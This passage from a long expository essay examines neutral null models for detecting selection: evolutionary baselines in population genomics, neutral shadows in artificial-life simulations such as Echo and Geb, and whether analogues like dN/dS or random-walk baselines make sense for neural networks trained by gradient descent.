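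They recommend starting with a baseline model that contains the processes certain to be at work in the species, and inferring positive selection only from what this baseline can't explain:

1. Match the simulated data to the real data, including the sample size, masked regions and any tendency to miss rare variants.
2. Add mutation, recombination and gene conversion, using a range of rates if the true ones are uncertain.
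3. Add population history, purifying selection and the background selection that it causes.
4. Simulate the baseline with and without sweeps, to find how often a test would give false positives and which sweeps it could detect.
5. Apply the test to the real data.

The third step is circular, since estimates of population history usually assume no selection, and estimates of selection require a history. In 2020, Parul Johri, Brian Charlesworth and Jeffrey Jensen proposed estimating both together by approximate Bayesian computation. The researcher draws possible values for the history and the distribution of fitness effects, simulates DNA with them, and keeps the values whose simulated data most resemble the real data. Unlike methods that first fit a history to synonymous variants, this doesn't require those variants to be neutral or free of background selection. The 2020 version used a simple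 history, with no population structure or migration.

Johri, Pfeifer and Jensen (2023), in *Developing an evolutionary baseline model for humans*, applied the approach to the Yoruba of West Africa. Background selection weakens with distance from functional DNA, whereas a change in population size affects the whole genome, so the pattern around functional DNA helps to separate their effects. They inferred that the Yoruba population had recently grown sixfold.

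When genes are sparse in a genome, researchers may be able to avoid the circularity in another way. *Inferring demographic and selective histories from population genomic data* describes estimating human population history from 146 regions far from any known functional site, then holding that history fixed while estimating the fitness effects of mutations in coding DNA.

*A whole-genome scan for evidence of positive and balancing selection in aye-ayes* used a previously inferred population history as the baseline for its null. The scan covered the genomes of five aye-ayes, which are lemurs from Madagascar. Their population had shrunk long ago, probably when humans arrived, and again recently, probably from loss of habitat. The researchers simulated each of 14 chromosomes 100 times under this history and used the results to set their thresholds for detecting selection. Including the history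 reduces the risk of mistaking the effects of the recent decline for selection, but the null could not reproduce local variation in mutation and recombination rates because there were no detailed maps of these rates for the species.

The fourth step can show that the available data are insufficient to answer a question. Johri and colleagues give the example of a study that could detect a sweep only if the beneficial mutation had an advantage above 1% and the sweep ended within the last 0.1Nₑ generations (1,000 generations for an effective population size of 10,000). Finding no sweeps would be little evidence against older or weaker ones.

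A baseline without positive selection may also hide real sweeps. If sweeps have shaped the data used to estimate population history, the fitted history may include a bottleneck that never happened, and the sweeps will then not stand out against the baseline. Crisci and colleagues raise this concern about demographic corrections in general. Johri and colleagues accept that a baseline may fit the data and still omit important processes, and that failing to detect positive selection doesn't show it was absent. Their procedure makes a claim of adaptation at a particular site more credible, but it's less suited to estimating the total amount of adaptation.

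### Using the rest of the genome as the null

Many researchers avoid specifying a population history. Instead, they calculate a statistic for every gene or stretch of DNA and treat the most extreme 1% or 5% as candidates for selection. They use this outlier approach because population growth and bottlenecks affect the whole genome, whereas a sweep affects the DNA around one site. The rest of the genome therefore seems to provide a null that already reflects the population's history.

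The weakness of an outlier scan is that every distribution has a tail. A scan that picks the top 1% of 20,000 genes will return 200 candidates no matter how many genes selection has acted on. If selection has acted on 1,000 genes, the scan must miss at least 800. Genes also differ in mutation rate, recombination rate and background selection, so the tail may mostly contain genes that are unusual in those respects. A bottleneck also makes genealogies vary more across the genome, which produces more extreme values even without selection.

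Crisci and colleagues saw this happen with iHS, a statistic that detects variants on unusually long stretches of shared DNA, as expected if they spread quickly. They looked for clusters of neighbouring variants whose scores all fell in the most extreme 1% at either end of the distribution. The outcome depended mainly on the number of polymorphic sites in a region. Neutral regions with many such sites were more likely to contain these clusters than selected regions with few, and strong selection tends to leave few. Most of the selected regions that the scan detected had experienced only weak selection.

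An outlier scan can still be a reasonable way to choose genes for further study, but Johri and colleagues argue that a baseline is needed to tell whether the outliers are more extreme than expected and whether selected genes would fall in the tail. They argue that statistics that seem specific to sweeps need a baseline too. Researchers first took significant values of H in fruit flies as evidence of widespread positive selection, but Molly Przeworski showed that several neutral population histories could also produce them.

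### Whether neutrality is still the right starting point

In 2018, Andrew Kern and Matthew Hahn argued that biologists should abandon neutral theory as a general account of molecular evolution. They said the original evidence for it was unreliable and that genomic data show that adaptive variation is ubiquitous within and between species. Jensen and colleagues, several of whom later wrote the 2022 recommendations, replied in 2019 that Kimura and Ohta's main ideas had proved correct.

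The best evidence for Kern and Hahn's side comes from fruit flies. If α is near 0.5, positive selection fixed about half of the amino-acid differences between species, too many to call a small minority. Selection also affects nearby neutral variants. Neutral theory predicts that diversity rises in proportion to population size, but diversity varies far less between species than population size does. *Natural Selection Constrains Neutral Diversity across A Wide Range of Species* (Corbett-Detig, Hartl and Sackton, 2015) uses the relationship between recombination and diversity to argue that selection at linked sites helps explain the mismatch. If linked selection affects nearly all sites, a null model with only mutation and drift describes almost no real DNA.

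Jensen's side can accept linked selection. The baseline model includes background selection, which follows from the purifying selection that neutralists have accepted as common since the early 1970s. In humans, α is only about 0.1, and most changes to DNA fall outside protein-coding genes. Positive selection at any given site is therefore likely to be rare, even though it happens often enough to matter across a genome. Inferring a rare cause requires stronger evidence than inferring a common one, and starting with the common causes reduces the number of sweeps that researchers infer by mistake.

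Part of the disagreement is over what neutral theory claims, which more data on linked selection can't settle. *Pervasive Natural Selection in the Drosophila Genome?* includes in the theory the claim that selection has negligible effects on linked neutral variants, so linked selection counts against it. *Non-Darwinian Molecular Biology* takes the central claim to be that most mutations are nearly neutral in themselves, even if selection at linked sites affects their frequencies. On that definition, frequent sweeps could strengthen the nearly neutral theory, because they reduce the effective population size and let more slightly harmful mutations drift.

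De Jong and colleagues argue that many of the tested predictions don't distinguish neutral theory from selectionism. Both sides accept purifying selection, so both expect an ω below 1 and slow evolution in important genes. Critics have used the dependence of polymorphism on recombination rate against neutral theory, but it is also consistent with both views. De Jong and colleagues find more promise in predictions that combine polymorphism with divergence. α is one measure that does this, but changes in constraint and population size can still bias it. A stronger test would estimate those changes along each branch of a family tree before attributing the remaining substitutions to adaptation.

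Jianzhi Zhang's group has proposed that adaptation could be common and still leave data that look neutral. Chen and Zhang (2020), in *Antagonistic pleiotropy conceals molecular adaptations in changing environments*, sought to explain why populations evolving in constant laboratory conditions typically have an ω above 1, while comparisons of natural genomes almost always give an ω below 1. Antagonistic pleiotropy, in which the same mutation helps in one environment and harms in another, could explain both.

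Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive tracking with antagonistic pleiotropy results in seemingly neutral molecular evolution*, developed this into a general model. From experiments that measured the fitness of many mutants, they estimated that about 1% of amino-acid mutations are beneficial. Because these mutations are much more likely to become fixed than neutral ones, they should make up about 99% of substitutions. If each were 1,000 times as likely to become fixed as a neutral one, they alone would raise ω to 10, whereas Chen and colleagues put the usual genome-wide value between 0.05 and 0.25.

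In the model, changes in the environment stop most of these mutations before fixation. Suppose one copy of a mutation appears in a population of ten million individuals, each with a single copy of the gene. The mutation gives a 2% advantage now but a 3% disadvantage after the environment changes. If the environment changes after 200 generations, the mutation, unless lost by chance, will be about 55 times as common but still very rare, and it will then decline. If the environment stayed the same for 1,000 generations, the mutation would reach a frequency of about 98%. When the environment changes every few hundred generations, the population keeps adapting, but few of the mutations responsible become substitutions, and most substitutions are neutral.

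The model depends on such mutations being harmful on average. Song and colleagues compare it with models in which the average effect is about zero or positive, and say that only theirs gives both a low α and a low ω. Their model challenges the neutralist claim that beneficial mutations are rare, but keeps the claim that most substitutions are neutral. *A new theory of molecular evolution* (University of Michigan, 2025) therefore overstates the result when it says that the study turned the older theory on its head.

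The group also let yeast evolve for 800 generations in constant or changing environments. According to a reviewer's summary in the journal's published peer-review file, ω was roughly 1.5 to 2 in constant environments and 0.8 to 1.8 in changing ones. This supports the idea that environmental change prevents beneficial mutations from becoming fixed. It is weaker evidence that this process dominates in nature, and another reviewer noted that the process could occur without contradicting neutral theory. Reviewers of the first version questioned whether a few genes in artificial environments could represent whole genomes, and asked whether a stricter threshold would leave far fewer beneficial mutations.

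The necessary trade-offs may also be rare. Sane, Miranda and Agashe (2018), in *Antagonistic pleiotropy for carbon use is rare in new mutations*, measured the effects of 80 single mutations in *E. coli* on growth with different carbon sources. Only 11% of the mutations, and about 4% of the beneficial ones, improved growth on one carbon source and reduced it on another. This doesn't refute the model, because carbon sources are only one kind of environmental difference, but most beneficial mutations must have such trade-offs to rise and fall as the model proposes.

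Comparing more species is unlikely to decide between this model and neutral theory, since both predict mostly neutral substitutions. Repeated samples from one population would be more informative. In a population with a million copies of a gene, ten generations of drift change the frequency of a variant that starts at 50% by only about 0.16 percentage points (one standard deviation). A swing of five percentage points that reverses whenever the environment does, and recurs in separate populations, would be strong evidence of fluctuating selection.

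Even then, the variant might only be hitchhiking with another that is under selection. Researchers could find out by engineering the single change into otherwise identical organisms and measuring their fitness in each environment. If most of the variants that rise and fall were beneficial in some environments and harmful in others, and harmful on average, Zhang's explanation would gain a great deal of support. If nearly all had no effect of their own, the swings would still show selection nearby in the genome, but neutralists would be right about most individual variants.

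## Neutral shadows: switching selection off in artificial life

In a computer simulation of evolution, an experimenter can switch selection off for every variant at once while mutation, reproduction and death continue. If she instead engineers one variant into otherwise identical organisms, she learns only about that variant. Researchers in artificial life, who build populations of programs or simulated creatures that copy themselves with errors, began switching selection off in the 1990s to find out whether their simulations kept producing adaptations or whether what lasted had done so by chance.

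### Evolutionary activity

In 1992, Mark Bedau, a philosopher, and Norman Packard, who created one of the simulations, introduced a measure called evolutionary activity, based on the idea that useful innovations tend to persist. The experimenter chooses which components to track, such as whole genotypes or single genes, and gives each one a counter. *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) uses a version in which the counter goes up by one at every time step in which the component exists, so a component's activity is its age. Other versions add the component's frequency in the population, so that common components gain activity faster.

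The diversity, D, is the number of different components present. The total activity is the sum of their activities, and the mean activity is that total divided by D.

Useless components can also last a long time, so these numbers need a null model. For each run, the experimenter creates a neutral shadow, a second population that follows these rules:

1. When a creature is born in the real run, a randomly chosen member of the shadow reproduces.
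2. The child inherits its parent's genotype, unless a mutation gives it a new one. Mutations are as frequent as in the real run.
3. When a creature dies in the real run, a randomly chosen member of the shadow dies.

Shadow creatures have no location, eat nothing and never meet. Events in the real run affect the shadow, but never the reverse.

Genome researchers have to estimate population history and mutation rates, often from the same DNA they want to test, but the experimenter can copy both from the simulation into the shadow. If the real population crashes from 500 creatures to 50, the shadow crashes at the same moment, so she won't mistake the effects of a bottleneck for selection. Selection still influences the shadow indirectly, because it helped determine when the real creatures were born and died, but it doesn't affect which shadow genotypes survive.

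### Separating adaptation from luck

Suppose she records the age of every genotype at regular intervals, and gets these counts:

| Age in time steps | Real run | Shadow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 99 | 300 | 800 |
| 100 to 199 | 150 | 250 |
| 200 to 299 | 100 | 100 |
| 300 to 399 | 80 | 30 |
| 400 or more | 170 | 20 |
| Total | 800 | 1,200 |

Genotypes aged 200 to 299 are equally common in both distributions, so an age of 250 is no evidence of adaptation. Bedau and colleagues put their threshold where the two distributions cross, which would be in this band. They calculate the "new activity" by adding the activities of components in a narrow window around the threshold and dividing by D. These components have only just lasted long enough to look adaptive, so a positive value suggests that adaptations are still appearing.

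That threshold is lenient, because luck alone produces as many genotypes of that age as the real run contains. With a threshold of 400, 1.7% of the shadow's records would pass, compared with 21% of the real run's. If luck produced old records at the same rate in both runs, it would account for about 13 of the 170 in the real run. She couldn't tell which 13, though, and the records aren't independent, since one long-lived genotype can appear in many of them.

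Rechtsteiner and Bedau, in *A Generic Neutral Model for Measuring Excess Evolutionary Activity of Genotypes*, summarize the mismatch as the excess activity:

excess activity = (observed mean − neutral mean) / neutral mean

If the mean age is 300 in the real run and 100 in the shadow, the excess activity is 2. A neutral system has an average excess activity of zero.

### Echo

Bedau and colleagues applied the method to Echo, a simulation by John Holland in which agents collect resources, fight, trade and exchange genetic material. Agents reproduce when they have gathered enough resources to copy their chromosomes, so fitness depends on the other agents rather than on a built-in score.

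The results depended on the mutation rate. With almost no mutation, one genotype filled the population and its age rose by one at every time step. The raw activity therefore grew steadily, but it grew just as fast in the shadow, so this growth was not evidence of adaptation. With extremely frequent mutation, nearly every child had a new genotype, and Echo again matched its shadow. Fitter agents may still have left more children in these runs, but no genotype lasted long enough for the statistic to detect an advantage. An excess of zero is therefore weak evidence against selection when mutation is this frequent.

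Echo clearly exceeded its shadow at intermediate mutation rates, provided agents also interacted often and faced a fairly high resource tax. New activity was positive, but neither diversity nor mean activity kept growing. Bedau and colleagues called this bounded adaptive activity. In a third class of behaviour, adaptations keep appearing and total activity grows without limit. The team found this only in the fossil record, where they tracked families of species.

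The fossil record has no shadow, however. Bedau and colleagues assumed that a family that left fossils had probably persisted because it was well adapted. Koonin warns against this kind of assumption, and it makes the contrast between Echo and life on Earth less secure than the one between Echo and its shadow.

### Purifying selection in the excess

Bedau, Snyder and colleagues (1997), in *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems*, had earlier tested two simpler systems. In Evita, small programs copy themselves on a grid, and the only way to be fitter is to copy faster. In Packard's Bugs model, agents search for food, and an inherited table determines where they jump based on the food they sense nearby. Both systems had far more activity and lower diversity than their shadows.

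But most of the adaptation happened early. The Bugs population made at least three major improvements in the first fifth of the run, and after that, equally good genotypes replaced one another by drift. Evita behaved similarly.

Purifying selection probably explains much of the excess in these later periods. In the shadow, a mutant is as likely to survive as its parent, whereas in the real run selection removes the harmful ones. Suppose nine out of ten mutants die immediately and the tenth is neutral. Successful replacements then arise a tenth as often, so at low mutation rates a genotype lasts about ten times as long as in the shadow. The excess activity is 9, even though no beneficial mutation has occurred.

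The shadow thus represents strict neutrality. As with DNA, rejecting it doesn't show which kind of selection acted or that a particular genotype was necessary. Later in the Evita run, selection kept fast-copying programs in the population, but which of the equally fast programs was present depended on chance.

### A generic neutral model

Each simulation needs its own shadow, and systems measured against different shadows are awkward to compare. *A Generic Neutral Model for Quantitative Comparison of Genotypic Evolutionary Activity* (Rechtsteiner and Bedau, 1999) therefore proposes a single model with adjustable parameters. It has N individuals, each with a fixed number of genes, and each gene has a fixed number of possible versions. At every time step, r randomly chosen individuals produce children, which may mutate, and the children replace r other randomly chosen individuals.

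They compared this model with tailored shadows for two versions of Bugs. In one, all the food lay on a strip one cell wide, and in the other it filled a square block. The generic model closely matched both shadows across a wide range of mutation rates. In all the neutral models, the mean age of genotypes was roughly proportional to 1/m, where m is the probability that a newborn carries a mutation. Kimura's neutral substitution rate implies the same relationship when mutations are rare, since halving the mutation rate doubles the average time between substitutions.

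In the real strip world, mean age was roughly proportional to 1/m^2.2, where m is the mutation rate, so halving m made genotypes last about 4.6 times as long. Rechtsteiner and Bedau couldn't explain this exponent. It is based only on data from mutation rates of about 5% or more, because at lower rates the simulations were too short to measure ages properly.

Rechtsteiner and Bedau found that excess activity in the strip world stopped falling and rose again when nearly every newborn carried a mutation. A bug has to stay on the strip to eat, and at such high mutation rates almost no children inherited the ability to stay there. The bugs already on the strip therefore faced little competition and could live indefinitely. Their genotypes outlasted those in the shadow partly because these bugs had reached the strip first.

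The generic model saves work, but it still depends on the system under study because Rechtsteiner and Bedau set N and r to the averages from each real run. They describe their comparison as a preliminary test, and both worlds they used were versions of Bugs.

### Geb and the drifting shadow

Alastair Channon writes in *Passing the ALife test* that his simulation, Geb, was the first artificial system to pass the test for unbounded activity. Its agents live on a grid of 400 squares, where they move, mate and kill one another. Each agent has a small neural network that grows according to inherited rules and is shaped by evolution, not gradient descent. Channon tracked parts of the rules that the agents actually used.

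Channon ran Geb 20 times for six million time steps. In a typical run, total and mean activity kept rising much faster than in the shadow, and new activity stayed positive. The crossing point was at about 142,000, but components of that age were common in the shadow by the end of the run, so he used a stricter threshold. In the last million time steps, fewer than 3.5% of the shadow's activity values exceeded 280,000, while about 27% of the real run's values exceeded 320,000. Three of the 20 runs failed, two through near-extinction and one because the only surviving species stopped reproducing.

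After Geb passed the test, Channon found two weaknesses in it. One was its use of the mean. If there are 50 components and one never disappears, that component alone adds 20,000 to the mean after a million time steps, even if all the others disappear quickly. He recommended the median instead, but the median rose in both Geb and its shadow, and the difference between them was inconclusive.

Channon's more serious objection was that the shadow drifts away from the run it's meant to represent. After millions of time steps of selection, the components in Geb are probably similar to one another, and a mutation in one is fairly likely to produce another that works. The components in the shadow have scattered at random. The shadow then shows what the population would be like if selection had never acted, but he wanted to know what would happen if selection stopped acting on the current population.

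### Channon's correction

Channon, in *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents*, solved this by resetting the shadow. Every 1,000 time steps, he made it an exact copy of the real population and let it evolve under random selection until the next reset. At the end of each interval, a component scored:

- +1 if it was present in the real run but not in the shadow
- −1 if it was present in the shadow but not in the real run
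- 0 if it was present in both or in neither

If a component survives 100 intervals in the real run, and the shadow loses it in 30 of them, its normalized activity score is 30. For a component that selection doesn't affect, the real run and the shadow are interchangeable, so positive and negative scores are equally likely. The most negative score in a run therefore indicates how high a score chance alone could produce. No component in Channon's 20 new runs scored below −30, so he treated scores above 30 as evidence of adaptation. If harmful components caused the lowest scores, this threshold would be too strict.

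The interval between resets must be long enough for the shadow to lose components, but short enough to stop it from drifting again. Channon checked that 1,000 time steps was long enough for the shadow to frequently lose even long-established components.

Geb passed the revised test too. In a typical run of more than eight million time steps, normalized total, mean and median activity all kept rising, and new activity was positive. Five of the 20 runs failed through near-extinction or stagnation, which Channon attributes to the small population. The result is good evidence that selection was preserving components and that new ones kept proving useful, but weaker evidence that the process would continue forever, because a finite run can't show that activity will never level off. Channon says only that there is reason to believe it would continue.

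De Pinho and Sinapayen (2026), in *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, simulated agents that eat one another and inherit traits such as speed and lifespan. They treated each value of a trait as a component. Raw total activity seemed to grow without limit in 8 of 20 runs. After they subtracted a regularly reset shadow, no run passed, and total and median activity became negative. Neutral components should score about zero on average, so scores well below zero don't show that selection was absent. De Pinho and Sinapayen suggest that activity became negative because random selection let the shadow keep a greater variety of components.

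*The MODES Toolbox*, by Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues, points out that even the median will rise indefinitely if selection preserves just over half of the components unchanged, however little the population innovates. The paper also notes that a shadow is hard to build for many systems, because the experimenter has to find every event in which selection acts and replace its outcome with a random choice. In Geb, these events are births and deaths, but in gradient descent the loss influences every weight update, so it's less obvious what to randomize and what to leave in place.

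## What neutral change would mean in a network trained by gradient descent

Gradient descent has no separate selection step that an experimenter could randomize, the way Channon randomized births and deaths in Geb. Calculating the slope of the loss combines mutation and selection in one step. DNA mutations, by contrast, arise whether or not they are useful, and selection acts on them afterwards. Biologists' tests rely on this separation because it provides neutral changes whose rate doesn't depend on selection.

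### Randomness in training

Chance enters training through the initial weights and the random batches, but neither acts like mutation. The initial weights are set once, before the loss has any influence, whereas mutations keep arising as a population evolves. Batches add noise throughout training, but this noise reaches the weights only through the loss. If a weight doesn't affect the network's output for any training example, its gradient is zero in every batch and the noise can't move it, while DNA with no function would continue to mutate.

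Other proposals for a counterpart to mutation have the same difficulty. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) treats training as an evolutionary game and suggests that mutation comes from the network's uncertainty when it models noise in the data. That noise can also change the weights only through the slope of the loss.

### A neutral change that hardly happens

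The nearest counterpart to a synonymous mutation is a change to the weights that leaves the network's function unchanged. For example, if a network has one input, x, and two weights, and its output is w₁ × w₂ × x, then doubling w₁ and halving w₂ gives the same output for every input, much as changing the codon TTT to TTC gives the same protein. The hypothetical numbers below show why a dN/dS ratio based on such changes would fail.

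Let w₁ = 2, w₂ = 0.5 and x = 1, and let the target output be 3. The loss is half the squared error, ½(w₁w₂ − 3)². The output is 1, so the error is −2. The slope of the loss is −2 × 0.5 = −1 with respect to w₁, and −2 × 2 = −4 with respect to w₂. With a step size of 0.01, gradient descent moves w₁ to 2.01 and w₂ to 0.54.

The product w₁w₂ determines the function. We can track the neutral part of the change with w₁² − w₂², which rescaling alters even when the product stays the same.

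| | Before | After one step |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ × w₂ (the function) | 1 | 1.085 |
| w₁² − w₂² (the neutral coordinate) | 3.75 | 3.7485 |

Rescaling doesn't affect the loss, so the loss has no slope in that direction and the neutral coordinate hardly moves. It moves only because each step is a short straight line, while the set of equivalent weights is a curve. In this example, a step of size η with an error of e multiplies w₁² − w₂² by exactly 1 − η²e², which here is 0.9996. By the time the network reaches its target, the product has tripled and the neutral coordinate has fallen by about 0.4%.

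Dividing the first change by the second gives a ratio of about 57. Halving the step size would double the ratio for the first step to about 114, with the same data and loss. Unlike the mutation rate in dN/dS, the step size doesn't cancel out, because halving it halves the change in the function but quarters the change in the neutral coordinate.

Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, would also alter the ratio. If it shrank the weights by 0.1% per step, the neutral coordinate would fall to 3.741, a change about six times as large. The neutral coordinate can't serve as a clock, because how fast it changes depends on the programmer's settings and the size of the error.

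Real networks have many coordinates of this kind. *Neural Mechanics* (2020) uses a network's symmetries to derive how weight decay, momentum (which carries part of each update over to the next), random batches and finite steps move particular combinations of weights. It could describe the motion of 12,751 combinations in one image classifier. These predictions could help check a theory of training, but they describe motion that the training settings determine, whereas a neutral clock needs random changes that accumulate at the same rate in the neutral and functional classes.

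*A single determinant for the rate of yeast protein evolution* reports that selection on synonymous sites in yeast makes dN/dS meaningless without a correction. The two-weight network has the opposite problem, because rescaling is neutral but training produces almost no rescaling.

### Populations and fixation

Most training runs involve only one network. Each update changes the only copy, so a change doesn't have to spread through a population, and there is no polymorphism for drift or selection to act on. A later update can also undo an earlier one. If we called every update a substitution, the word would no longer imply that a change had survived competition with alternatives.

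A researcher could make something like a population by training ten copies of a network from the same initial weights, each with its own random batches. But the copies wouldn't reproduce or compete, so a unit that developed in three of them wouldn't drift toward appearing in all ten or in none. The θ/i rule for the site-frequency spectrum wouldn't apply, because it comes from lineages that merge at random times. Here all ten lineages separate at the same moment, which makes their genealogy a star, so a negative Tajima's D would reflect the design of the experiment.

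She might instead try a McDonald–Kreitman test, comparing the differences among the ten copies with the changes they have all undergone since the start. *Statistical properties of neutral evolution* points out that the biological test implicitly assumes a constant rate of neutral substitution. Training, however, usually slows as the slopes flatten, and programmers often reduce the learning rate too. A more basic obstacle is that neutral polymorphisms and substitutions in DNA share a single cause, whereas random batches cause the differences among the copies and the average slope of the loss causes most of the changes they share.

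Three searches of a large preprint archive found no version of dN/dS or the McDonald–Kreitman test for networks trained by gradient descent, although one may have been published elsewhere.

### Networks that evolve by mutation

The biological tests carry over more easily to neuroevolution, in which a program trains networks by mutation and selection. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020) analyses a procedure that makes random changes to the weights and favours those that lower the loss. If the changes are small, the average of many runs follows the same path as gradient descent with a learning rate of

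βσ²/2

where σ is the typical size of a mutation and β is the strength of selection.

Despite this equivalence, a drift-based neutral null for neuroevolution would not work for gradient descent, because averaging removes the drift. In a single neuroevolution run, random noise moves every weight, including those that don't affect the loss. With σ = 0.001, an unused weight would typically end up about 1 away from its initial value after a million steps (0.001 × √1,000,000). Gradient descent without weight decay would leave it at its initial value. The spread of unused weights could therefore serve as a neutral clock in neuroevolution but not in gradient descent.

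*Neuroevolution in Deep Learning* (Galván, 2021) describes another source of neutral changes. In some systems, each gene specifies a part of the network, and mutations in a gene have no effect on the network if its finished form doesn't use that part. Galván knew of no studies of neutrality in the evolution of deep networks, but these neutral mutations are easy to identify.

Researchers have used a version of dN/dS in genetic programming, where programs rather than networks evolve. They divided mutations into those that changed a program's fitness and those that didn't, and compared the proportion accepted in each class. When survival was random, the ratio stayed near 1. When a population had converged on a program that solved a fixed task, the ratio fell to zero, because selection rejected every mutation that changed fitness. The researchers could count the attempted mutations directly,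 whereas biologists have to infer how many arose. Because they defined the neutral class by its effect on fitness, its neutrality couldn't be disputed, as that of synonymous mutations in yeast has been.

Knowing the mutation rates also helps detect selection when there is no neutral class. *Robust monomer-distribution biosignatures in evolving digital biota* (2011) studied self-copying programs and compared how often mutation produced each of 28 instructions with how common that instruction became. The two frequencies should match under neutrality, but all 28 instructions deviated significantly. GET became common even when mutation rarely produced it, because it often improved fitness. RETURN was often lethal and stayed rare in nearly all runs. Gradient descent provides no comparable record of changes that arose but failed to spread.

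### Looking for drift in the weights

In *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training*, Danovski, Soriano and Lacasa (2024) tested directly for neutral drift in a network with 83 parameters that learned to identify three species of iris from four measurements of each flower.

Danovski and colleagues trained a network, then trained it 20 more times after altering each initial weight by at most 0.00000001. The loss followed the same curve every time, but the weights of the different runs slowly moved apart, and even smaller alterations gave a similar result. They could also set many of the trained weights to zero, one at a time, with little effect on the loss. Perhaps the runs were drifting apart in directions that had little effect on the loss.

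To check, they calculated two quantities for each weight w over a run of T steps:

displacement = |w(T) − w(0)| / |w(0)|

distance travelled = the sum of |w(t) − w(t−1)| over all steps

A drifting weight should travel a long way but finish near its starting point. For example, 4,000 steps of 0.001, each up or down at random, cover a total distance of 4 but typically end only about 0.06 from the start. If every step went the same way, the weight would end 4 from the start. In the run that Danovski and colleagues plotted, displacement was roughly proportional to distance travelled, and no weight travelled far but finished near its starting point. They concluded that "naive neutral drift" was unlikely.

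They suggest instead that the loss continued to push the weights outwards. This loss keeps falling as a network becomes more confident in answers it already gets right, so the weights can go on growing after the network has learned the task. Runs heading for different minima would then move further apart.

This is weak evidence about neural networks in general, because it comes from one run of a very small network and the test had little chance of finding drift. Every update used all the training examples, so nothing was random after initialization. Without weight decay, a weight that didn't affect the loss would have stayed constant. The test also examined weights one at a time, so it could have missed neutral directions that involve several weights, such as rescaling.

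Danovski and colleagues did find signs of flat directions, in which the loss barely changes. When they altered the weights late in training, the difference from the original run mostly stayed the same or shrank very slowly. They found flat directions but no drift, as the rescaling example would lead us to expect.

Random batches might produce some drift. Suppose that, over a range of values for a weight, half the training examples push it up and the other half push it down equally hard. The average loss is flat over that range, but individual batches still move the weight. The speed of the drift would depend on how much the weight's gradient varies between examples, so different weights would drift at different rates.

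A random walk is more useful as a null model for a common way of picturing training. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the weights vary most over a run. Researchers had noticed that the top two directions capture most of the variation, which might suggest that the loss guides the network along a simple path. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, calculated what would happen if every step were random. In a long walk with far more weights than steps, the kth direction accounts for a share of the variance equal to

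6 / (π²k²)

The top direction therefore accounts for 61% of the variance and the top two for 76%, although no direction was favoured in advance. A plot of the walk along any two of these directions is a smooth curve. So neither the concentrated variance nor the smooth curve is evidence that the loss shaped the path.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that the variances for a large image classifier, ResNet-50, resembled those of a random walk with drift. "Drift" here means a steady push in one direction, almost the opposite of genetic drift. They also found that the variances of a random walk pulled towards a minimum at first follow the same pattern as those of a walk with no pull, so a match with the random walk is weak evidence that the loss had no influence.

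### Whether gradient descent is a kind of selection

The lack of a population need not mean that there is no selection. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, argues that a single system can undergo selection if it meets three conditions:

1. Its features vary randomly.
2. Some states last longer than others.
3. A state lasts about as long as the states shortly before it, so that improvements can accumulate.

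His example is a lock with 23 wheels, each showing one of 26 letters. Guessing all 23 letters at once, at one guess per second, would take about 10²⁵ years on average. If each correct letter stays in place, the search takes about ten minutes, even though there is only one lock and it never reproduces.

Arthur says that stochastic gradient descent, which uses random batches, also qualifies. The batches make the weights vary. The slope of the loss tends to be steep far from the minimum and shallow near it, so good weights last longer than bad ones. A small learning rate keeps the weights similar from one step to the next. He acknowledges that the slope biases the variation, so it isn't completely random, but he compares this to selective breeding, in which people influence which variants arise.

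The argument gives a reasonable sense in which training resembles selection, but how long a state lasts can be a poor guide to how useful it is. In the two-weight network, if w₁ and w₂ are both zero, both slopes are zero, so gradient descent never changes the weights. The loss stays at 4.5, although many other weights would give a loss of zero. An unused weight can also last indefinitely. Arthur defines an adaptation as a feature that makes a state last longer, which could include both cases. His definition would also seem to exclude gradient descent that uses every example at each step, as in the iris experiment, because nothing then varies at random.

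Even if training is selection, we still need a null model to test whether selection produced a particular structure. Arthur excludes genetic drift from cumulative selection because neutral variants don't differ in how long they are expected to last. He also says it is an empirical question whether selection or neutral change explains a particular case of complexity.

### Candidate null models

A researcher who can't remove selection by itself can still remove other parts of the training process. The table lists six ways to do so, and the right one depends on which explanation she wants to rule out.

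| Null model | What it keeps | What it removes | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained weights (random-weight baseline) | Architecture, inputs and method of initialization | All training | Would the architecture and inputs produce this result without training? |
| Norm-matched random weights | Architecture, inputs and the overall size of each layer's trained weights | All other patterns in the weights | Is the result due only to the size of the weights? |
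| Shuffled labels (shuffled-label baseline) | Architecture, inputs, training method and the number of examples with each label | The link between inputs and labels | Would training produce this result with no real relationship to learn? |
| Shuffled weights | The exact values of the trained weights in each layer | Which connection has which value | Does the arrangement of the weights matter? |
| Random updates of matched size | Initial weights and the number and size of updates | The link between an update's direction and the loss | Would the same number of random steps produce this result? |
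| Early checkpoints (copies saved early in training) | The same initial weights and the first part of training | Later training | When did the structure appear? |

Training often makes weights larger, which can change a network's activations even if the weights have no meaningful pattern. For example, a sigmoid unit, which squeezes its input into the range from 0 to 1, turns an input of 1 into 0.73. If the incoming weights grow fivefold, the input becomes 5 and the output 0.993. Activations closer to 0 or 1 in a trained network than in an untrained one therefore don't necessarily show that the units have learned to detect something. Norm-matched weights, which are random but have the same overall size as the trained weights, would show whether size alone could explain the difference.

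Shuffling labels doesn't make training neutral. The loss still determines every update, and a large enough network may memorize the random labels. If a structure appears with both real and shuffled labels, it doesn't depend on the real relationship between inputs and labels, but it might still help the network memorize. Shuffling the labels is more like moving a population to a different environment than like running a neutral shadow.

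Random updates are the closest of the six to a neutral shadow, but they are hard to match to a real run. Random steps partly cancel, so a random path usually ends much closer to its start than a trained network does. A researcher can match the size of each update or the total displacement, but usually not both. Random updates also tend to damage the network's existing abilities, so they represent strict neutrality, with no counterpart to purifying selection.

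Early checkpoints provide an exact record of the ancestor, which biologists rarely have. But they aren't free of selection, because the loss influences the weights from the first update. A structure already present at an early checkpoint may have come from the architecture, the initial weights or a short period of training. An untrained copy of the same network can help separate these possibilities.

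### Made by training or required by the loss

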